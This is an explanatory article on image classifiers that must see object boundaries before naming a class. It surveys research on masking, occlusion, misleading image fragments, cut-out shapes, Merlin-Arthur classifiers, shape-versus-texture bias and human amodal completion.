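# Image classifiers that require object boundaries, and their robustness to occlusion and cut-out shapes

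## Classifying an image from part of it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "boat" or "the digit 8". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from large sets of labelled examples. Developers usually train and test them on whole pictures, but in practice a picture may show only part of an object, and that part can fit more than one class. For example, a handwritten 8 with its left-hand strokes covered looks like a 3.

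One possible remedy is a classifier that requires visible object boundaries before it names a class. An *object boundary* is the line where an object ends and its surroundings begin. When a cover hides part of an 8 and leaves what looks like a 3, the shape ends at the edge of the cover rather than the edge of the ink, so such a classifier could avoid answering "3". The closest published method is the Merlin-Arthur classifier, which Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained against an opponent that picks misleading parts of the image, as described in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. It has no rule about boundaries, and much of the argument for adding one is based on reasoning rather than experiments.

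In machine learning, "boundary" more commonly means a *decision boundary*. A greyscale image of a digit, 28 by 28 pixels, is a list of 784 brightness values, so it can be treated as a point in 784-dimensional space. The decision boundary between 3 and 8 is the surface in that space where the classifier's output switches from one digit to the other. It separates possible images from one another, whereas an object boundary is a line inside a single image.

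### Masks and fill values

A *mask* is a choice of which pixels of an image the classifier may see. Let x(u) be the brightness of the image at pixel u, and let m(u) be 1 where the mask leaves that pixel visible and 0 where it hides it. The classifier then receives the *masked input*

x′(u) = m(u) · x(u) + (1 − m(u)) · μ

where μ is the *fill value*, the colour that goes wherever a pixel is hidden. If m(u) is 1, the second term vanishes and the original pixel survives. If m(u) is 0, only μ is left. Three neighbouring pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, under a mask of 1, 0, 1 and a fill value of 0.5, become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. The formula follows Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, who also allowed values of m(u) between 0 and 1, and who offered random noise and heavy blur as alternatives to a constant colour.

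Most networks need a fill value for the hidden parts of an image. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that convolutional networks slide small filters across the image and so need a complete grid of pixels. Practitioners fill the gaps with black, a random colour, noise or blur, but Jain and colleagues see no clear justification for treating any of these as neutral. In one of their examples, a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified a photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle" after they blacked out random squares of it. Vision transformers cut an image into tiles and process the tiles as a set, so one can leave out the hidden tiles altogether.

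With handwritten digits, the fill value μ also affects whether the cut is visible. If μ matches the colour of the page, the strokes of a masked 8 seem to have been drawn to end at the cut. In their digit experiments, Wäldchen and colleagues used a fill value of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This dark grey differs from both the black page and the white ink of that dataset, so the classifier can in principle detect the *cut edge*, an edge made by the mask rather than the object.

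### Why part of the image is missing

Many methods explain a classifier's output by hiding pixels and watching how the output changes. If a network returns "dog" for a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms, an engineer can mask the owner, then the dog's snout, and compare the results. Other methods look for a small set of pixels that is enough by itself to produce the output. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), for instance, describes a search for the smallest smooth mask under which the network's response still reaches a chosen level. The algorithm or second network that picks the mask is called a *mask selector* here. A selector can be helpful, looking for pixels that support the true class, or hostile, looking for pixels that support a wrong one.

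The other reason part of an object may be missing from an image is that something blocks it, as when a lamp post stands in front of a car or a hand covers most of a mug. The hidden pixels take on the colours of the obstacle instead of a chosen fill value, and nothing in the input marks which pixels belong to the object and which to the obstacle. A classifier that copes well with uniformly grey gaps may therefore still do badly on a street scene.

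### Three ways to mislead a classifier by hiding things

An attacker who controls which parts of the image stay visible can attack the classifier in three ways, which need different defences. The dog and digit examples below are illustrations, not experimental results.

Occlusion can hide the evidence for the correct label. If a sheet of cardboard covers the dog in a photo of a dog and a person in a coat, only the person remains visible. A classifier that must always give a label will then choose one for something still visible, perhaps the coat. The attacker here may place a plain, opaque object anywhere in the view, up to an agreed size, but may not change the pixels that stay visible. No classifier can recover a dog that is completely hidden, so the best it can do is give no answer.

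A *fragment* is a real piece of an object, shown without the rest, and it can resemble another class. The attacker picks the mask, usually with a limit on how many pixels it may leave visible, and the defender fixes the fill value. Fragments are worse than plain occlusion because the remaining pixels, all genuine, positively support the wrong class, as when the right-hand strokes of an 8 form a 3. This works in only one direction, since hiding parts of a 3 can't supply the strokes it lacks. A physical object can also create a fragment, such as a drainpipe covering the left side of an 8 in a painted house number.

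A *cut-out shape* is a figure that appears in the outline of the mask but not in the image itself. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with an all-black image. If a cat-shaped region stays visible and random noise fills the rest, a classifier detects a cat, although every visible pixel is black. To create such a shape, an attacker needs a plain region of the image, a fill that contrasts with it, and roughly pixel-level control over the mask's outline.

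Cut-out shapes can arise without an attacker. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) discusses a bird photograph on which four optimisation algorithms had searched for the smallest set of pixels that would preserve the answer "bird" while all the other pixels were random. All four produced masks in which black pixels formed a bird's head that was not in the photograph. The answer happened to be correct, but drawing a new bird took fewer pixels than showing the real one. The same search could presumably draw something else if its target were a different class.

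Robustness therefore depends heavily on which masks the attacker may use. An attacker who can hide any combination of the 784 pixels in a small digit image has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible masks, whereas a rectangular window of fixed size has fewer than 784 possible positions. A rectangular window cannot cut out the shape of a cat, but it can cut something close to a 3 out of an 8, so limits on the mask's shape help against cut-out shapes and do much less against fragments. Researchers who build explanation methods already use such limits. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Fong and Vedaldi penalised ragged masks, generated masks at low resolution and jittered the image during the search to avoid "adversarial solutions".

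### Selecting pixels and changing pixels

Most research on fooling classifiers deals with attackers who change pixels. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, in which an altered image x* is an adversarial example for the original x if the classifier labels them differently, a human labels them the same, and the distance between them, measured in the features a human uses, is below a threshold δ. In the textbook case, the attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. The survey also lists dozens of physical attacks that use printed patches, stickers or patterned clothing, where the attacker designs what appears inside a limited area.

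A mask selector can only keep each pixel's value or replace it with the fill, so it cannot shift a pixel slightly or print a pattern of its own. In that respect it is a weaker attacker. But a guarantee against small changes does not cover masks, because replacing a white ink pixel with a fill of 0.3 changes its brightness by 70% of the full range.

The part of the definition that relies on human judgement also fails. A person shown only the right-hand strokes of the 8 will also read a 3, so the standard of correctness has to be the class of the whole image rather than human judgement of the masked input. Wäldchen and colleagues write that hiding parts of an object should not make a classifier assign it to a different class, just as tiny changes should not alter the classifier's decision. A classifier can meet that requirement only if it has an output for cases where the visible pixels do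 not determine the class.

### Completeness, soundness and abstention

*Abstention* means answering "don't know". To allow this, the designer adds one more output to the network, so a classifier for ten digits distributes its probability over eleven options.

Two scores then measure the classifier on masked inputs. *Completeness* is how often it returns the right class on masks from the helpful selector. *Soundness* is how often the hostile selector fails to make it return a wrong class. Both terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a checker who does not trust it. Wäldchen and colleagues also took their names from that theory, calling the classifier Arthur, the helpful selector Merlin and the hostile one Morgana.

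The scores treat an abstention differently, as a count from an invented example shows. The classifier is given ten test images, five 8s and five 3s, each once under a helpful mask and once under a hostile one.

| Images | Mask from | Right class | "Don't know" | Wrong class | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 8s | helpful selector | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Five 3s | helpful selector | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 of 5 |
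| Five 8s | hostile selector | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Five 3s | hostile selector | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 of 5 |

Completeness is the share of cases the classifier gets right under the helpful masks, which is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The one abstention and the one wrong answer both count as failures. Soundness is the share of cases under the hostile masks in which the classifier avoids a wrong class. The classifier gave two right answers and abstained five times, so soundness is 7 out of 10, or 70%.

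Soundness is 70% overall but only 40% on the 8s, because all three failures are 8s that the hostile selector made the classifier label as 3s. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore state their guarantees in terms of the worse of the two classes. They saw a similar imbalance in completeness in their own experiments, where with very small masks the classifier tended to keep completeness high on only one of the two digits.

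Neither score means much without the other, because a classifier that always abstains has perfect soundness and zero completeness. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, found a similar imbalance when they trained a pixel-based Merlin-Arthur classifier on ImageNet-1k, which contains 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its soundness was 99.65%, but its completeness was 35.06%. An ordinary ResNet-50 with access to the whole image reached 76.01% accuracy. Completeness counts both wrong answers and abstentions as failures, so the 35.06% figure doesn't show how many of the remaining photographs the classifier got wrong and how many it abstained on.

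### When an explanation is evidence

Safety researchers care about classification from part of an image because they want to check a classifier's reasons as well as its answers, in settings such as driving or medical imaging where a mistake can be serious. An explanation method might highlight a few pixels forming a curve as the apparent reason the classifier returned "3". If a hostile selector can find the same curve in an 8, and the classifier again returns "3", the curve does not distinguish the two digits.

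The curve becomes weaker evidence for a 3 as more 8s contain it. If it occurs in every 3 and in three out of five 8s, then among 100 images of each digit, 160 contain the curve and 100 of those are 3s. An image with the curve therefore has a 62.5% probability of being a 3. This probability is called the *precision* of the feature. If every 8 contains the curve, its precision drops to 50%, the same as guessing. The highlighted pixels can look convincing to a reader even when their precision is no better than chance.

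A developer can also deliberately train a network to produce innocent-looking explanations. Wäldchen and colleagues did this with census records instead of images. They trained networks to predict a person's sex, included the sex column among the inputs, and added a penalty whenever an explanation method gave that column weight. They repeated this for six common explanation methods. The networks were about 98% accurate, compared with 75% for a network without the column, so they were clearly using it, but none of the six methods highlighted it strongly.

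A hostile selector can test an explanation without relying on how it looks. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could run their own hostile selector against a commercial classifier, such as one that screens job applicants, and require high soundness before accepting the selected features as the true basis of its decisions. The result depends on the auditor's resources. If the auditor's selector is much weaker than the one the company uses to pick its explanations, it may miss misleading features, and the measured soundness will be too high.

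## What ordinary classifiers do with fragments

A standard classifier has no "don't know" output, so it names a class for whatever pixels it receives. Experiments published between 2018 and 2022 gave little evidence that its confidence, the probability it assigns to that class, drops when most of the object is missing. Developers therefore may not be able to catch these cases by discarding low-confidence answers. Newer work has revised the explanation for these results, but it has mostly measured how well networks recognise shapes, not how their confidence changes when much of an object is missing.

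### Confident answers from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for very small sets of pixels that preserve a network's classification. They call it *overinterpretation* when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "bird" and "ship".

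Their search starts from the whole image. An algorithm tries hiding each pixel behind the dataset's average colour, finds the one whose loss reduces the network's confidence least, and hides that pixel for good. It then repeats the process with the pixels that remain. If f(x′) is the probability that the network gives its original answer on the masked input x′, the aim is a minimal set of visible pixels for which

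f(x′) ≥ τ

where τ is a chosen threshold. With τ set at 0.99, the sets covered on average less than 5% of the image, or about 50 pixels out of 1,024.

Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every test image. A ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, classified 92.5% of the images correctly, whether whole or masked. Its confidence averaged 3.5 percentage points higher on the masked ones. Four people shown 100 of the masked images classified 19.2% correctly, when guessing would give 10%. People classify roughly 94% of whole CIFAR-10 images correctly.

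When Carter and colleagues instead kept a random 5% of the pixels, the same network's accuracy fell to 10%. A network can't recognise objects from just any small subset of pixels, but for most images a search with access to the network can find one that is enough. This search is a helpful selector, in the previous section's terms, and Carter and colleagues did not run a hostile one. However, their search preserved the network's original answer whether it was right or wrong, and wrong answers consistently needed fewer pixels than right ones. It is therefore plausible that a hostile selector would not need many pixels either.

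On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of those pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza they showed the plate and the table behind it, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they showed sky. Carter and colleagues found overinterpretation even in a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small pixel changes. Averaging several networks, or dropping random pixels during training and testing, increased the number of pixels needed but did not remove the problem.

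### Patches scored one at a time

A BagNet is a network that scores small square patches of an image separately and averages the results. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built it by modifying a ResNet-50 so that no patch score depends on anything outside a square of 9, 17 or 33 pixels. If e(p, c) is the evidence that patch p provides for class c, and there are N patches, the total evidence for the class is

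E(c) = (1/N) · Σ e(p, c)

and the class with the highest total wins. The formula has no term for how the parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would therefore provide more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

The 33-pixel version included the correct class in its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. A 33-pixel square covers about 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, matching AlexNet, the network that set off the current wave of deep learning.

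Because every patch has its own score, Brendel and Bethge could list the patches that scored highest for a class, including patches from photographs of something else. The top evidence for "tench", a large fish, was often a set of fingers against a greenish background, because people who photograph a tench usually hold it up. Text on a T-shirt wrongly counted as evidence for "book jacket", and typewriter keys for a handheld computer. Brendel and Bethge picked these patches from the whole dataset, so the examples don't show what share of photographs contain such a patch.

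BagNets ignore the arrangement of image parts by design, and ordinary networks also ignore it to different degrees. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into textures that kept the local features but destroyed the overall layout. The accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled images much harder. The researchers also hid a grid of evenly spaced patches, first one at a time and then all together, to test whether the effects added up. For VGG-16, the effects were nearly additive when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks combined distant parts more, and the scrambling method doesn't work on them, so their comparison with BagNets is weaker.

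### Rearranged silhouettes

Silhouettes remove texture and background, leaving only the object boundary to classify. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) took silhouettes that networks had labelled correctly and rearranged their parts, which kept most of the local edges but disrupted the overall shape. People's accuracy dropped to 28%, while the networks kept giving the same labels. The reverse test made small changes along the contour but kept the overall shape intact. People recognised these images without difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify them.

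The networks in that study, AlexNet and VGG-19, also failed on plain outline drawings and on photographs of glass figurines. Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks treat an object's bounding contour like any other edge. A classifier that requires object boundaries would have to tell the two apart. The networks' limitation may come from their training rather than their design. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* describes networks that, after further training on images of shapes, could classify them from the bounding contour alone.

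Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, applied the same idea to animals. They cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. This made people, but not the networks, worse at naming the animals. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), changes meant to make the networks more brain-like didn't help. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) note two weaknesses in the method: flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

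Networks can classify fragments that people find meaningless, but they can also miss objects that people can piece together. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* reports a test in which people and networks identified objects from broken outlines by choosing from twelve options. People scored between roughly 20% and 80%, depending on how broken the outline was, while most networks stayed just above chance.

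### Texture against shape

For several years the usual explanation for these results was that convolutional networks classify by texture. This explanation comes from a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, who combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. *Shape bias* is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports a shape bias of about 0.96 for adults and typically between 0.2 and 0.4 for networks.

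Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment was skewed. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so there was more of it, and it included pieces of contour. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They tested twenty people and twelve networks on 800 photographs in 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly damages the object's overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. The table shows how much of the accuracy on the original photographs remained after each change.

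| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Smoothing away the texture had a limited effect on the basic ResNet-50's accuracy, but the finer shuffle removed most of it. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on *local shape*, the form of individual parts. They acknowledge that part of the drop could be an artefact, because shuffling creates straight cut edges that don't belong to the object, and the finer grid creates more of them.

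A network that relies on local shape is probably at least as easy to mislead with a piece of an object as one that relies on texture. A fragment lacks the object's overall outline but can keep local shapes intact. The basic network kept 83% of its accuracy when the 3 × 3 pieces, each about 75 pixels wide, were in random order.

### Visual anagrams and a developmental diet

Doshi and colleagues emphasise another defect of shape bias, which is that it can rise without the network getting better at recognising shapes, because it is a ratio. Suppose a network gives 30 answers that match the shape and 70 that match the texture, for a shape bias of 0.3. If training cuts the texture answers to 10 and turns the other 60 into unrelated mistakes, the shape bias rises to 0.75, although the network still gives only 30 answers that match the shape.

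Doshi and colleagues therefore built a test that texture can't influence. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network earns a point only if it names both objects. With nine possible categories, random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%. The *configural shape score* measures whether a network uses the arrangement of parts.

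Scores varied widely across the 86 networks. BagNets, which classify 41% to 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly, scored 1.4% to 5.5%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Two vision transformers of the same size, with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, scored 23.6% and 77.8%. The first was trained on class labels and the second, SigLIP, on images paired with text. The highest scores approached those of people, so claims from 2018 and 2022 that networks have no access to overall shape do not hold for the best current designs.

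To find the source of the difference, Doshi and colleagues experimented on DINOv2, a transformer that learned from images without labels and scored 61.1%. Letting each image tile exchange information only with tiles one or two steps away sharply reduced the score when they did this in the middle layers. Allowing only the more distant exchanges had little effect. Methods designed to raise shape bias, such as training on photographs with swapped textures, barely changed the configural score.

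Lu and colleagues instead trained a network on low-quality images before high-quality ones. Their "developmental visual diet" imitates how human eyesight develops from birth to the age of 25. The first images are blurred and almost colourless, with the faintest contrasts removed, and the quality improves as training continues. In the middle version of the method, one pass through the training set represents two months of life.

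On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images, a normally trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the diet raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. The version that emphasized shape most reached a shape bias of 0.90, within the human range, though with lower accuracy. Contrast mattered most, as training with the contrast schedule alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone. Presenting the stages in random order weakened the effect.

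A high shape bias can be misleading, so the results on hidden shapes are more informative. Lu and colleagues used scenes whose elements together form a larger shape, which the network has to name. The normal ResNet-50 named 8.7% of the shapes correctly. The strongest version of the diet raised this to 36.2%, a clear improvement that still left most shapes unrecognized. A ResNet-50 trained on swapped textures scored only 14.3% despite its high shape bias. GPT-4o scored 15.2% when told to look for the shape, but it and the other commercial models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier.

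### Errors or predictive features

Researchers disagree about whether reliance on local cues is a fault. Carter and colleagues call it a pathology, and a network that finds a traffic light in a patch of sky does seem to be making a mistake. The opposing view is that training reinforces any feature that predicts the label. Brendel and Bethge argue that local features predict ImageNet labels well enough that a network doesn't need to learn more. In some fields, a specialist would also want a network to use local features. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images depend heavily on texture, which makes sense when the classes include farmland and housing.

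One way to separate the two views is to train a new network on fragments alone and test it on fragments of unseen images. If local cues were only quirks of a trained network, the new one would learn nothing useful. BagNets are trained and tested this way, and they perform well. Carter and colleagues also trained a ResNet-20 on random 5% selections of pixels, and it reached 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, five times the rate of guessing. The 92.5% accuracy they report after training on a selected 5% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a trained network chose those pixels to support a particular class, and their positions could have revealed the class.

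A second experiment supports the other side. Carter and colleagues took the 5% pixel selections that one ResNet-18 had classified with 94.8% accuracy and gave them to a second ResNet-18, trained the same way from a different random start. The second network classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. It should have done far better if the selected pixels held evidence that any competent classifier would use. Much of the first network's confidence in these pixels is evidently specific to that network, which was used to select them.

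Tests on unfamiliar images should also separate the views, because a real property of the object should hold up better under changed conditions than a coincidental pattern in the dataset. In Doshi and colleagues' comparison, networks with high configural scores were more robust to image noise (a correlation of 0.81) and relied more on the object than the background (0.76). For shape bias, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.32. These networks also differ in size and training data, so sensitivity to arrangement may not be the cause.

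On balance, predictive features better explain why networks behave as they do. That explanation does little to help someone defend against an attacker who chooses the inputs, because a feature that predicts well on average can still fail in the cases the attacker chooses. Fingers on a green background may have high precision for "tench" in ImageNet, where most people holding something up that way are holding a fish. But an attacker can take a photograph of a person holding a trout and leave only the fingers visible.

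### Why recognising shapes is not enough

The digit example suggests that even a network with human-level shape recognition would misclassify fragments. The right-hand strokes of an 8 have the shape of a 3, so a classifier that is excellent at recognizing shapes will identify them as a 3. Better shape recognition could even make it more confident in the wrong answer. To reject the fragment, the classifier has to detect the cut edge, which people can often do.

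None of the 2025 studies tested for this. Every anagram shows all 16 pieces of a complete object, and only correct names count toward the score. Burgert and colleagues came closest, since their participants could press a button marked "not clear" and a network's answer counted only if its probability exceeded 0.5. But each photograph showed one of the 16 categories, and refusals and wrong names both counted as errors, so a network that sensibly declined to name every shuffled image would have scored zero.

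The arithmetic of confidence adds to the difficulty. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. For a classifier that only separates 3s from 8s, with scores s₃ and s₈, the probability of a 3 is

P(3) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₃ − s₈))

which depends only on the difference between the scores. Suppose a complete 3 produces scores of 12 and 9. The difference is 3, and the probability is about 95%. If a fragment of an 8 produces scores of only 6 and 3, there is much less evidence for either digit, but the difference is still 3 and the probability is still about 95%. A confidence threshold would treat the two images identically.

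Ordinary training does not correct this and may make it worse. Every training image has a class label, and the network's score improves when it assigns more probability to that class. The standard recipe that Burgert and colleagues used also includes random cropping, which cuts out part of each photograph and enlarges it. A crop that contains only a dog's head is still labeled "dog", so the network is trained to classify fragments, and declining to classify one would count as a mistake.

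## How a visible boundary rules out a fragment

A classifier that can abstain still needs a way to tell a fragment of an 8 from a complete 3. The strokes can be identical, but a real 3 has blank page to its left, while the pixels to the left of the fragment are hidden and could contain anything.

### Both sides of an edge

An object boundary runs between pairs of neighbouring pixels, with p on the object and q just outside it. The boundary is visible at that point only if the mask shows both:

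m(p) = 1 and m(q) = 1

At a cut edge, m(p) = 1 but m(q) = 0, so the stroke could stop there or continue across half the image. *Boundary coverage* is the share of pixel pairs along an object's boundary in which both pixels are visible. If a digit's outline consists of 80 pairs and the mask shows both pixels in 60 of them, the coverage is 75%.

A developer can calculate coverage from the whole image, but a classifier that receives only the masked input can't, because that input doesn't show how much of the outline is missing. The classifier can do a simpler check of whether each visible stroke ends at visible page or at the mask.

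Suppose the classifier answers "3" only if it finds blank page in the places where an 8 would have ink and a 3 would not. Any 8 has ink in at least one of those places. The hostile selector can hide that ink but can't turn it into blank page. The classifier therefore doesn't answer "3" in either case, because the ink contradicts that answer if the selector leaves it visible, and the required blank page is still missing if the selector hides it.

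The argument depends on the visible pixels being genuine and on the classifier being able to tell a hidden pixel from a blank one. It also depends on 8s reliably having ink in the expected places, which is only roughly true of handwriting because some people leave the loops open. The argument is theoretical, and no published experiment appears to have trained a classifier on such a rule.

### Seven-segment digits

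The digits on a digital clock are simple enough to check the argument exactly. Each digit has seven segments, three horizontal (top, middle and bottom) and four vertical (upper left, upper right, lower left and lower right). Every segment is either lit or dark, and a dark segment stands for blank page. In the version used here, the 6 has a top bar and the 9 has a bottom bar. If the upper-left segment of a 3 is visibly dark, the top and middle bars visibly end there.

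A 3 lights the three horizontal segments and the two on the right. An 8 and a 9 also light these five. If all ten digits are equally likely and the mask shows only those segments, their precision as evidence for a 3 is 1/3. If the mask also shows that the upper-left segment is dark, the precision rises to 1, because an 8 and a 9 both light that segment.

The table repeats the calculation for every digit. The last column gives one of the smallest sets of segments that leaves a single candidate.

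| Digit | Other digits with the same segments lit | Precision of the lit segments | A smallest set that identifies the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1/2 | middle dark, lower left lit |
| 1 | 0, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 | 1/7 | top dark, middle dark |
| 2 | 8 | 1/2 | lower right dark |
| 3 | 8, 9 | 1/3 | upper left dark, lower right lit, middle lit |
| 4 | 8, 9 | 1/3 | top dark, middle lit |
| 5 | 6, 8, 9 | 1/4 | upper right dark, lower left dark |
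| 6 | 8 | 1/2 | upper right dark, lower left lit |
| 7 | 0, 3, 8, 9 | 1/5 | bottom dark, top lit |
| 8 | none | 1 | upper right, lower right, lower left and middle lit |
| 9 | 8 | 1/2 | lower left dark; top, upper left and upper right lit |

An 8 on a seven-segment display lights every segment, so lit segments alone can never rule it out. Identifying any other digit therefore requires evidence of at least one dark segment.

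Three segments are enough to identify the 3. The dark upper-left segment leaves 1, 2, 3 and 7 as candidates. The lit lower-right segment eliminates the 2, and the lit middle segment eliminates the 1 and the 7. The dark lower-left segment could replace the lower-right one, and the lit bottom segment could replace the middle one. The upper-left segment has no substitute because it is the only one in which a 3 differs from a 9, so a mask that hides it always leaves both digits possible.

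The whole boundary of the 3 is visible only if all seven segments are visible, since both dark segments touch the ends of lit ones. But the classifier can answer safely once the part of the boundary that separates a 3 from the other digits is visible, even if something covers the rest.

This shortcut works only if the list of alternatives is complete. Two dark segments identify a 1 only because the image must show one of the ten digits. A switched-off display and a capital L have the same two dark segments. A classifier that might encounter objects outside its list of classes would need to see more of the outline, or at least some of the object itself.

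Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues use a similar idea to explain a network's answers in *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018). They borrow the term *pertinent negative* from medicine, where it means a finding whose absence is necessary for a diagnosis. Cough, cold and fever fit both flu and pneumonia, for instance, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. For one handwritten 3, their method marked a missing short horizontal line at the top. Adding it would have changed the network's answer to "5".

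The method searches for a small addition δ to the image x that changes the answer, by minimising

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The term f is low once another class scores higher than the original. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few pixels. AE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce typical images, so the last term penalises additions that make the digit look unnatural. The constants c, β and γ weight the terms.

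A pertinent negative found in this way describes one network's behaviour. If adding ink to the upper left of a 3 doesn't change the network's output, the method won't mark that spot. That network could also misclassify a fragment of a 9 as a 3.

### When hidden pixels look like blank page

The protection disappears if the fill matches the background. When black fill covers the two left-hand segments of an 8 on a black display, the classifier receives the same input as for a complete 3. It has to give identical inputs the same answer, so however much it is trained, it must either accept the fragment as a 3 or abstain on real 3s as well.

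A fill in the colour of the ink causes the opposite error. Covering the two dark segments of a 3 with white turns it into an 8, because the fill looks like the missing strokes. The classifier needs to distinguish ink, page and hidden pixels. The dark grey fill that Wäldchen and colleagues used for digits makes this possible, but in colour photographs any fill colour might also occur in the scene. A developer could avoid the problem by giving the network the mask m(u) as an additional input, so that it doesn't have to infer from colour which pixels are hidden.

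The theory and the experiments of Wäldchen and colleagues differ in how they represent hidden pixels. In their definitions, a masked image is a set of pixel positions with their values, and hidden pixels are left out of the set. Their trained networks receive a full grid, with a constant or random value in place of each hidden pixel. A proof about the sets applies to the filled grids only to the extent that the network can recognise the fill.

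Dhurandhar and colleagues treat a black pixel as the absence of any signal. This suits their search for missing strokes, but they also search for strokes that are sufficient on their own, by turning the other pixels black. The remaining strokes then appear on a background that looks empty. They may be sufficient for the network only together with that background, part of which the method created.

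### Guessing what the mask hides

Another option is to let a second network fill the gap with plausible content and then classify the completed image. But several completions usually fit the visible pixels. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, studied this problem with masked autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct hidden tiles of photographs. In one test, the mask hid the place where a cross might have another arm. A straight edge and an arm matching the one on the opposite side fit the visible pixels equally well.

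The original network's reconstructions were on average closer to the extra arm. Li and colleagues then continued training one copy on 100,000 natural images and another on *texforms*, altered versions of the same images that keep texture and some coarse form but break up the objects. The first copy's reconstructions were still closer to the arm, while the second's were closer to the straight edge, with a mean squared error of 0.0074 against the edge and 0.2468 against the arm.

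Both copies received the same visible pixels, so the difference came from their training images. A reconstructed boundary reflects the network's training and shouldn't count as evidence of where the object ends. A network whose training favors a 3 could reconstruct the patch of blank page that the boundary test requires.

Wäldchen and colleagues describe a similar problem with photographs of ships. If the mask leaves only the ship visible, a generator trained on the same photographs will fill in water around it. A classifier that relies on the water will still output "ship", so the masking test won't reveal the fault.

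### How people assign edges to objects

Natural scenes contain many more partly hidden objects than fully visible ones, according to *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, a review of brain-imaging research. *Amodal completion* is the perception that an object continues behind whatever covers it. The psychologist Albert Bregman demonstrated it in 1981 with fragments of several capital Bs. The fragments are hard to read on a blank page, but the letters become obvious when an ink blot fills the gaps between them.

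Gerbino (2020), in *Amodal Completion Revisited*, shows a more extreme case with five separate squares. Depending on where he adds a cover, the same squares look like the visible parts of a letter E, a tall rectangle or some unfamiliar shape.

Nakayama, Shimojo and Silverman (*Perception*, 1989) explain such effects by distinguishing *intrinsic* contours, which belong to the object, from *extrinsic* ones, which result from something covering it. Extrinsic contours depend on how objects happen to line up, so they carry no information about the hidden object's shape. Nakayama and colleagues argue that the visual system must remove them before it compares a shape with stored templates. When the blot in Bregman's picture is visible, the cut edges seem to belong to it. Without the blot, they seem to belong to the fragments, which then look like odd, separate little shapes.

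A classifier that discarded the cut edges and chose the closest template could still answer "3" for part of an 8. To avoid this error, it would also have to track which areas are unknown.

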